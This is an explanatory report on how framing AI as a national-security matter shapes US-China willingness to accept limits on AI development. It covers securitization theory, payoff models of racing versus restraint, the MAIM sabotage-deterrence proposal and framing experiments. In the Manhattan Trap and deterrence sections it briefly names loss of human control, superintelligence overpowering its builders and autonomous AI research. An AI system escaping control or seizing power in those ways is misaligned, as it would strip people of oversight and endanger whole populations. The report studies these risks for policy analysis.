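# Security framing and international limits on AI competition

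## What does it mean to treat AI as a security matter?

Governments have long treated a few technologies, such as codes and nuclear reactors, as matters of national security. Since the late 2010s, the United States and China have done the same with artificial intelligence (AI), particularly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A security framing presents AI as a matter of national survival, military strength or strategic economic power, so officials judge it by its effect on rivals. Meanwhile, some of the firms that build frontier models have asked for limits on the pace of AI development. It is not obvious whether a state with a rival or a firm with a competitor should find a limit easier to accept. The answer depends largely on which threat the state has in mind and what kind of limit is proposed.

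The firms are mostly American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) or Chinese (DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others). In Washington, the White House sets policy and the Commerce Department writes the export controls, which are legal restrictions on selling chips, chip-making tools or remote computing to named countries. In Beijing, the State Council and the foreign and commerce ministries present the policy of Xi Jinping's government. Other states build few frontier models but matter as suppliers, customers and allies. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) points to components so specialised that only a few manufacturers make them. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Firms also help shape the framing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology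 companies spreading the race narrative while the data firm Palantir won up to $10 billion in contracts.

### Securitization

The standard account of how an issue becomes a security issue, a process called securitization, comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the process begins when someone with authority, usually a minister, a government or a military leader, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survival faces an existential threat. This "referent object" is most often the state. The speaker also says that the matter is urgent and claims the right to take exceptional measures that the ordinary rules of politics would not permit. This is a "securitizing move", and it becomes securitization only when the relevant audience, which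 may be the public or other elites, accepts both the threat and the remedy.

Under this definition, the threat doesn't have to be real. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet governments have treated terrorism as an emergency since 2001. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitization means the portrayal persuaded people, whether or not the state's survival was at stake. A grave danger can also go unsecuritized because nobody with the authority to be heard presses the case. Two people can therefore agree on how far governments have securitized AI even if one thinks it could end humanity and the other thinks such talk is marketing.

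Scholars disagree about how exceptional the measures have to be. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, quotes the strict test from the 1998 book, which requires an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between states or other units that result from breaking free of rules. Much AI policy does not meet this test. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report their training processes and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class this as normal politics because drug makers and aircraft builders have similar duties. They think a regime in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above some level of capability would probably need securitization first.

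In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. This proposal would presumably also count as securitizing AI. The same claim of emergency could justify either a project to speed AI up or a control regime to hold it back. Some critics of the Copenhagen School want governments to securitize climate change because doing so could free up resources for dealing with it.

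### Rivalry and shared danger

The measures that a security framing justifies depend largely on what people think the danger is. In a rivalry framing, the danger is that another state gets ahead, while in a shared-danger framing it is the technology itself, which threatens all states through accidents, misuse or loss of human control.

Donald Trump framed AI as a rivalry in August 2026, when he told business leaders at the White House that "we're way ahead of number two", and that number two was China, according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he also asked American companies not to slow down, to keep their dominance over China. A similar Chinese example comes from state media and commentators rather than a leader. According to Asia Times, they attributed the American wish for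 AI talks to a fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the race.

Xi has described AI as a shared danger more directly than Trump has. At the White House in September 2026 he spoke of a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November he called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The nearest American equivalent under Trump is a September White House fact sheet that set up talks on the technology's "risks and benefits". Biden's order had gone further, naming biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as areas of pressing risk, though it still aimed to protect US national security. In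 Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

Such statements are not a reliable measure of what each government fears. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) interpret Beijing's interest in joint rules as the strategy of a country that is behind in models and hardware and gains if everyone else slows down. The two governments' framings can also overlap. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described both as worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, a danger that neither has to blame on the other.

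Official documents differ measurably in their vocabulary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They counted 696 references to China in the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of their codings in that report and 1.60% in Biden's order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. The comparison is limited because it covers only two documents, which serve different purposes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that institutional mandate, and perhaps the party in office, may explain the gap.

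Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, built a theory of great-power behaviour on a similar contrast. According to the abstract on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, his dissertation contrasts "national securitization" with "humanity securitization" and argues that where the national version prevails, great powers put their own power ahead of common survival. The Copenhagen School had already offered a reason why the national version might usually prevail. As Buzan and Wæver (2009) recall in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, states find it easy to cast each other as threats, but it is harder to find an audience for a threat to everybody.

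The contrast does not always hold. A state that fears AI-designed bioweapons only for its own sake may force its developers to adopt safeguards that also protect everyone else. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give this example and conclude that what officials choose to protect matters less than how they frame the threat and what they then do. That seems right, because a government can talk only about its own nation's safety and still be describing a shared danger.

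### Weapons and growth

Officials who call AI a strategic asset sometimes mean its military value and sometimes its economic value. The military sense covers targeting, drones, intelligence and cyberattack. The 2019 commission report treats AI in this sense, as does China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to put commercial technology to military use. The economic sense covers productivity, market share and control over supply chains. Dodge and Hochberg think a great power needs independent AI for both purposes. They complain that the US National Security Strategy of November 2025 stressed the economic side of China's challenge, whereas the first Trump administration had treated China as one of the main states trying to revise the world order. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called China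 and the United States "leading AI powers" in May 2026 and spoke of development, governance and common welfare, but did not mention military use.

Over a long enough period, the concern about economic competition turns into the concern about military power. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that in 1790 Europe and India each held about a quarter of world manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land surface. An official who has this history in mind will not be much reassured that a rival's AI is only for business. The difference still matters for limits, because states can give up a particular weapon without touching the rest of the economy, while a cap on general-purpose models would also restrict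 commerce.

### What a limit can restrain

A limit is any agreed restraint on AI, and the word covers agreements with very different effects.

| Limit on | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | No AI system may decide on its own to launch a nuclear weapon | Training stronger models; most other military uses |
| Capabilities | A ceiling on training compute, the processing that goes into a model, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP) | Better methods below the ceiling |
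| Pace | A waiting period of, say, six months between one generation of models and the next | Reaching any level of capability in the end |
| Secrecy | Each side notifies the other of serious AI incidents | Everything except hiding accidents |

Only the ceiling and the waiting period restrain the competition itself. A waiting period is a form of pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up. The ban on autonomous launch rules out one frightening use but leaves both countries free to build the best models they can. Incident notices may prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but they don't limit the competition either.

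The September 2026 agreement between Washington and Beijing belongs in the last row. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which provide for talks and a bilateral channel for incidents ("SI incidents" in the American version, after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence"). A channel is weaker even than the example in the table, since it does not in itself oblige anyone to use it. A government can accept such an arrangement and keep racing at full speed, so signing one is little evidence of whether it would accept a ceiling.

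### Relative gains and the security dilemma

Suppose a one-year pause would spare two countries a serious accident but let the one behind close half the gap. Both would be safer, but the leader might still refuse because it would lose ground to its rival. A state's relative gain is what it gains compared with its rival.

Dodge and Hochberg reason almost entirely in these terms. They write that states will undermine any framework that stops them from improving their relative standing, and that China will join one only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage. This is the most uncompromising case against coordination, and plenty of diplomatic history supports it. But it assumes that no danger from AI is large enough for both countries to give up some advantage to avoid it. People who frame AI as a shared danger dispute that assumption. Whether coordination is worthwhile for each country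 depends on the size of the danger, the value of winning the competition and each side's chance of winning.

The security dilemma can produce a contest even between states that would be content with parity. In the classic formulation, which the political scientist John Herz gave in 1950, one state takes a step for its own safety, other states cannot tell whether the step is defensive or offensive, they take precautions, and everyone ends up less secure. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times reported. An American official can see such a rule as protection, while a Chinese official can see it as an attempt to hold China back and respond by building a domestic supply chain. Before the September summit,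 Chinese commentators had predicted that China would respond this way to further curbs, according to Asia Times. If they are right, the controls will eventually weaken the leverage they depend on.

AI makes this dilemma worse than most weapons do, because the same model serves attack, defence and ordinary business. According to Dodge and Hochberg's article, one model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could count (they note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this section). As an extreme case, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention that a state might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead.

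### Is it an arms race?

All this is usually called an "AI arms race", a term many analysts dislike. Scharre argues in the 2021 article that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon, and that military competition over it does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", which the military that best absorbs the technology will win. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that nobody has a good measure of who is ahead, and that people usually declare an arms race to press for spending, criticise incumbents or appeal for measures against risk.

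The Bennett School essay attributes the phrase's persistence to competition between firms. The leading American and Chinese companies are in a close to zero-sum fight for market share, and observers treat it as a fight between their countries. The essay considers the metaphor harmful for most other governments because it reduces their AI policy to choosing a side.

These are good objections to the word, but they do not resolve the worry behind it. Scharre himself warns that the perception of a race could lead states to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems, causing accidents that escalate a conflict. Officials only have to believe a rival is close for that to happen, even if defence budgets do not surge. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) leaves open whether the greatest source of risk is the race itself or the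 ambiguous period before AGI.

People who agree that AI is a general-purpose technology still disagree about what governments should do. Scharre thinks states can take concrete steps to reduce the risks of military AI. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that arms control, which counts and caps weapons, is a category error for AI, so the United States should deny its rivals chips and tools and move as fast as it can. A cap on AI could not work like a cap on missiles, which governments buy and own, because private firms would have to hold back products they sell every day.

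## How does a security framing change the incentive to accept limits?

The rivalry and shared-danger framings have opposite effects on a state's willingness to accept limits. The model below, made for this report, illustrates how they combine when two states decide whether to limit their AI development. Its numbers are arbitrary, so only the direction and rough size of the effects matter.

### A model with two states

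Each state either limits or races. If both limit, each gets b, the benefit of slower progress. If only one races, it gains an extra g, while the other loses l by falling behind. Any racing, by one state or by both, also costs each of them D, the expected harm from accidents, misuse or loss of control. One state's own payoffs are then:

| | The rival limits | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It limits | b | b − l − D |
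| It races | b + g − D | b − D |

A state with a rival considers the rival's payoff as well as its own. We can model this as the state's own payoff minus k times the rival's. When k is 0, the state ignores how the rival does, and as k approaches 1, it cares about little except the gap between the two payoffs.

In this model, a state whose rival races always does better by racing too, because a state that limits alone falls behind and still faces the danger. The payoff from racing exceeds the payoff from limiting by l + kg, which is always positive.

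If the rival limits, limiting is worth (1 − k)b and racing is worth (1 − k)b + g + kl − (1 − k)D. The racing state collects its own gain, counts part of the rival's loss as a further gain, and exposes itself to the danger. It will therefore answer a limit with a limit only if

D > (g + kl) / (1 − k).

If g is 2 and l is 4, the danger must exceed 2 for a state to accept limits when k is 0, and 8 when k is 0.5. A security framing can make a state less willing to accept limits by stressing rivalry, which raises k, or more willing by stressing shared danger, which raises the D that officials perceive.

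Part of the rise from 2 to 8 comes from counting the rival's loss as a gain. The rest arises because a disaster that hits both states leaves the gap between them unchanged, so a state that cares mainly about the gap discounts it. Such discounting is hard to believe for the worst dangers, since few leaders would mind the ruin of their own country less because the rival was ruined too. If a state counts the danger to itself in full and applies k only to the other gains and losses, the threshold at k = 0.5 is 4, so rivalry still makes a limit harder to accept, but by much less.

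Even a danger above the threshold does not guarantee an agreement, because both states racing is still a stable outcome, as is both limiting. Each state's choice then depends on how likely it thinks the other is to limit. With D at 10, a state with k = 0 should limit if it thinks the probability that its rival will limit is at least 1/3. At k = 0.5, that probability must be at least 5/6.

When the danger is below the threshold, a single round of the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each state races whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Repetition can rescue the deal. Suppose the states choose again every quarter, D is the cost of one quarter's racing, and both race for good once either catches the other cheating. A cheat gains g + kl − (1 − k)D a quarter until the rival finds out, n quarters later, and from then on loses (1 − k)D a quarter. If a payoff one quarter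 away is worth δ times the same payoff today, the deal holds when

δⁿ ≥ 1 − (1 − k)D / (g + kl).

With D = 1 and δ = 0.9, the rival must discover the cheating within six quarters at k = 0 and within one quarter at k = 0.5. The perceived danger would have to be four times as large to allow six quarters at k = 0.5.

| Weight on the rival (k) | Danger needed for a one-off deal | Confidence needed in the rival, if D = 10 | Quarters allowed for catching a cheat, if D = 1 |
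|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 33% | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 83% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 20 | no level is enough | even one is too many |

An inspection system that would satisfy two fairly relaxed states may be far too slow for two hostile ones.

The framing may also change g and l, the prizes and penalties of the competition. In the collection by Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not count on disarming a nuclear-armed rival. It could never test such an attack in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. If he is right, falling behind is bad but survivable. Reducing l from 4 to 1 lowers the threshold at k = 0.5 from 8 to 5. Fearon is more worried that AGI would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, a danger both states share. But in the same collection, Karl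 Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still drive a state to attack.

### What the published models assume

The best-known formal model is "Racing to the precipice" (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams cannot agree to a limit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with several teams that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so each is tempted to cut it, and every cut pushes the others to cut theirs. How much they cut depends on "enmity", which measures how much a team would mind a rival's safe victory and works much like k.

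When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's best level of safety is its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving enmity doubles safety to 0.4. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nothing, and found that the danger grows as teams learn more, because a team that knows its position can tell how much risk it has to take to win.

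Sarah Kreps, writing for Perry World House and RAND, holds almost the opposite view. She thinks states are most likely to miscalculate when they cannot tell how far a rival has got, so a faster and more transparent race to AGI might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that the speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Part of the disagreement seems to be over what rivals know about each other. Learning that a rival is keeping an agreement gives a state a reason to keep it too, but a leader that finds its rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

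Later models add uncertainty about who will win. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes one by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with the economics of patent races, where moving first brings an advantage. They found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner. The two-state model can produce a similar result. At k = 0.5, safety research that cuts D from 9 to 7 takes it below the threshold of 8. Two states that would have kept a limit now race, and they face a danger of 7 instead of none.

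Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) treat stability, risk and the sharing of benefits as connected problems that all need some technical control. They conclude that emerging technologies may call for international control on the scale that American officials proposed for atomic energy in the 1940s. They admit that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty and that there is no modern precedent. This remedy is much stronger than the mutual limit in the two-state model because the rivals would partly lose control over the decision to race.

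Whether a model predicts a race often depends on whether it lets states give enough weight to the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each state a security payoff equal to its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's. The coefficient is close to k, but the payoff contains no term for catastrophe. A state that pauses alone must therefore lose, and every player ends up with less safety than would be best for the world. The paper's justification is that domination by an opponent is an immediate risk, while misalignment, the failure of an AI system to pursue its makers' intentions, lies in the future. Some officials may think this way, but that does not show they would still do so after a serious accident.

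*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a different result by letting states rate catastrophe as worse than losing to a rival. In its model, two states choose between racing and pausing, and pausing becomes the best reply once the danger passes a threshold that depends on the gap in their capabilities. The paper uses 15% as an evidence-based estimate of the tail risk of catastrophe but notes that the underlying studies are uncertain. States are most tempted to cut corners when their capabilities are equal. For some parameter values, both governments race even though they accept that a race will probably end in catastrophe, because they fear the rival's head start more.

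These models mostly treat the danger as the same whoever builds the system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, models two identical players whose safety knowledge improves over time at the same fixed rate. The paper lists this as a limitation, because players that invest different amounts in safety research would face different risks. In practice, each government may well believe that its own laboratories are more careful than its rivals'. Fear of the technology can then give it a reason to finish first, and a shared-danger framing will support a limit only if officials think their own project is dangerous too.

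### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most direct argument that national security favours restraint. The case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing is still a mistake.

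If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack American data centres and chip plants before the United States finished building it. The rival might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The rival might also not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite war games by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict.

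Winning the AI race would also be dangerous for the winner. A system able to overpower any military could also destroy the state that built it, and the sudden leap in capability that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over their own country and end the liberal democracy the project was meant to defend.

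Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather accept limits if the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the state it betrays gets 0. (Their printed table matches these numbers only if the column player's payoff comes first.) A state should then cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is greater than one in nine, so even quite imperfect inspection might be enough. But this result depends on how much better mutual restraint is than every other outcome, and on both governments agreeing that it is better. In the two-state model, the threshold was five in six at k = 0.5 with a danger of 10, and no amount of trust was enough at k = 0.75.

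Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a state would build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it. Nathan Sears had argued that realists, who hold that states put survival first, contradict themselves when they ignore threats to humanity, because no state would survive human extinction. Katzke and Futerman answer that a state can recognise such a threat and still accept it to avoid one that looks more likely. In their example, the decision changes only if inspections or some other source of trust lower the estimated chance that China will build a superintelligence from 20% to below 10%.

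The argument works best against people who want to race for defensive reasons. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security and do not value dominance for its own sake. Dodge and Hochberg assume that states always try to improve their relative position, which amounts to a high k, and *The Manhattan Trap* does not show that they are wrong about current leaders. The argument is also weaker if AI brings military advantage gradually, because a decisive victory and a sudden loss of control are then both less likely.

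### What a state has to lose

A state has some reasons to be more cautious than a firm. An AI-assisted pandemic could kill millions of people and cost the developer's shareholders no more than the value of their shares, while the government would have to deal with the deaths, the economic collapse and possibly a war. The state therefore internalises harms that the firm can leave to others. Suppose a firm bears a tenth of the total danger, D, and does not care how its competitors do. It will keep a limit only if D exceeds 20, since a tenth of 20 equals its gain of 2. A state that bears all of D has a lower threshold as long as its k is below 0.75. On these numbers, a state could feel a good deal of rivalry and still accept a limit that a profit-seeking firm would refuse.

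The comparison is too favorable to states in some respects. A government bears the harm to its own population but not to everyone else's, and its ministers may leave office before the harm arrives. The comparison also gives the firm and the state the same g of 2, although a firm gains market share and a state may gain military power. Still, a state bears much more of the harm from a catastrophe than a firm does, and a security framing makes officials more likely to count that harm, because security agencies exist partly to protect the population.

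A state can also restrain firms that would find it hard to restrain themselves. A company that delays a model on its own may lose customers to a domestic competitor. If the government imposes the same delay on every company in the country, only foreign competition remains. Brundage thinks competitive pressure is already making companies cut corners on safety, and a common rule would remove part of that pressure. Governments can also offer rewards. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, with common standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They argue that firms would join because members could charge governments a premium and keep access to lucrative markets.

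A state with the power to bind firms may not use it. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis suggests that private development might even make governments more permissive. Officials may let companies press on towards superintelligence because they fear that any interference would spoil the country's chance of winning. Such a government has raised k without giving D much thought. Officials who recognise AI's military value first might therefore commit their state to racing before they take the dangers seriously.

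### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Unlike firms, states can also use force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a proposal on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because both states know this, neither makes the bid.

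The sabotage would escalate from covert interference and overt cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to broader hostilities. The main example of a red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. To keep the arrangement stable, states would discuss the red lines, make clear how they would respond, build data centres away from cities, and avoid hardening them so heavily that they appear to be preparing for a breakout. Inspections could come later.

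*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers something like this a possible default, since states have sabotaged dangerous technology before, as in the Allied attacks on the German nuclear programme in the Second World War and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Governments might police their own developers simply to avoid provoking an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence attractive because it slows both sides, whereas an ordinary race speeds both up. A state that can stop a rival's dangerous project also has an alternative to starting one of its own.

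The threat does not deter as easily as this suggests. In the two-state model, suppose the state that keeps the limit attacks a racing rival and stops its project with probability q. If a successful attack only ends the project, the racer is as well off as if it had kept the limit. So the threat doesn't change the decision unless an attack causes the racer some extra loss, such as wasted investment or damage from escalation. With k = 0.5 and D = 4, an extra loss of about 0.2 is enough if sabotage succeeds 90% of the time. The loss has to be 2 if it succeeds 50% of the time, and 8 if it succeeds 20% of the time.

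Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND making this objection, that a state loses much the same by giving up an AI programme as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less risky methods to avoid crossing a red line. This is a fair defence of threats as a way to slow a rival, but it is weaker than the claim in MAIM's name that malfunction is assured.

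Abecassis doubts that sabotage would succeed often enough. Developers can restore a damaged AI model from a saved copy, or switch off the power when malware starts to destroy hardware. By his account, even the successful Stuxnet attack on Iran affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. He concludes that states would move from denial, which makes a project fail, towards punishment, which threatens other things the rival values. This shift is much the same as raising the extra cost in the model, and it brings the two countries closer to war.

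Sabotage also requires a state to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that states can see chips and data centres but not new algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 for this reason. A government might mistake a large cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real bid until too late. Spying also creates friction, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can steal its methods. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute likewise questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

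Poor information could then make both sides strike early. If each side expects an attack as soon as the other suspects it of being close, waiting becomes dangerous. Arnold describes the resulting spiral of pre-emption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, whatever happened to the data centres. Better security may also make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if frontier projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

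Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these objections apply to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States would have the same poor information and the same motive to attack without the doctrine, and clear escalation ladders and talks about red lines would at least reduce the confusion. They say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They also do not think red lines have to be exact. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid.

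The reply on escalation is persuasive, because sabotage would occur without MAIM too, but it doesn't show that the doctrine would be stable. Everyone would notice the blackout in the power-grid example, whereas AI research may pass from humans to machines so gradually that a rival couldn't identify the day the line was crossed. The estimate of months or years is therefore not very reassuring if nobody can tell when that period began.

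Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to lead to cooperation. They argue that wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage would give each of them a reason to allow inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state that demands inspections by threatening an attack must already know when its rival has crossed the threshold, which is what the inspections were supposed to establish. He proposes setting the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could see and interrupt those steps more easily, though they would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for longer.

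## Does race talk change opinion and policy?

Critics of race talk believe it raises k, the weight that a state in the two-state model puts on its rival's position. Few experiments have tested this, and those that come closest found small effects or none. American policy since 2025 provides more evidence, but an election took place just before the policy changed, so it is hard to tell how much race talk contributed.

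### Messages about an arms race

In an early survey experiment, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested arguments about a US-China arms race. The experiment was part of a wider YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. All respondents in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. The control group read nothing more, while three other groups each read a different short news article. In the first, a senior National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

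Respondents then rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to keep the United States from falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other called for cooperation with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that Americans weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's view of military investment barely predicted their view of cooperation.

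The official's message did not noticeably raise support for military AI, and none of the messages noticeably raised support for cooperation. The only clear effect came from Musk's warning, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. (It is unclear whether this is a share of respondents or a change on the rating scale.) With three messages and two statements, there were six possible effects. Even if no message had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment could measure only the effect of adding an argument to a race framing, not the effect of the framing itself.

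Legislators matter more than the public for policy. In late 2021, two researchers at Purdue University emailed about 7,300 US state legislators about AI, randomly varying the message (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Some versions told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or one about police wrongly arresting a man because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and the control version only described the organisation that sent it. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control, and expert information raised it by 28%.

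Economic and geopolitical messages drew no more engagement from legislators than ethical ones. Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that this was true regardless of party. The result is modest evidence against the idea that talk of China is especially effective with politicians. Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, which a legislator can do without changing any view about regulation. The emails also went out before ChatGPT, when few state legislatures had AI bills to debate.

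The public's responses may still indicate how officials would respond. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, cites a meta-analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally responded to treatments as the public did. It also cites studies that found fairly large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions, so its third experiment tested 117 British members of parliament. An official who sees AI as similar to a nuclear weapon might therefore react differently from a voter.

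More recent studies have mostly measured what people want from AI rules without varying what they are told about a race. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. People who saw AI as riskier were more in favour of putting safety ahead of innovation. These results are consistent with rivalry reducing support for joint rules and fear of the technology making people more cautious. But China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, differ from the other five countries in many ways, and people who already distrust AI may notice more of its risks.

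A vivid threat from China could have the opposite effect to the one critics expect. In the small pilot *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, readers of an online forum imagined that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI, and that advisers unanimously recommended a strike. Exposure to this scenario was associated with higher estimates of cooperation. The sample was tiny and unusual, so the result justifies little beyond running a larger experiment.

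### Simulated races

Other researchers run experiments in which people compete. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe move, worth one step forward, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. The more often players chose the unsafe move, the greater their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

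Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices. But players in the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe move about equally often, and a separate test of attitudes to risk did not predict players' choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations. The most reliable was the opponent's last move. After an opponent's unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 1.8 times as high. They also found that falling behind made players less safe, but this result is fragile. When both players had just played safe, the one ahead was less likely to turn unsafe, with a p-value of 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite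 direction.

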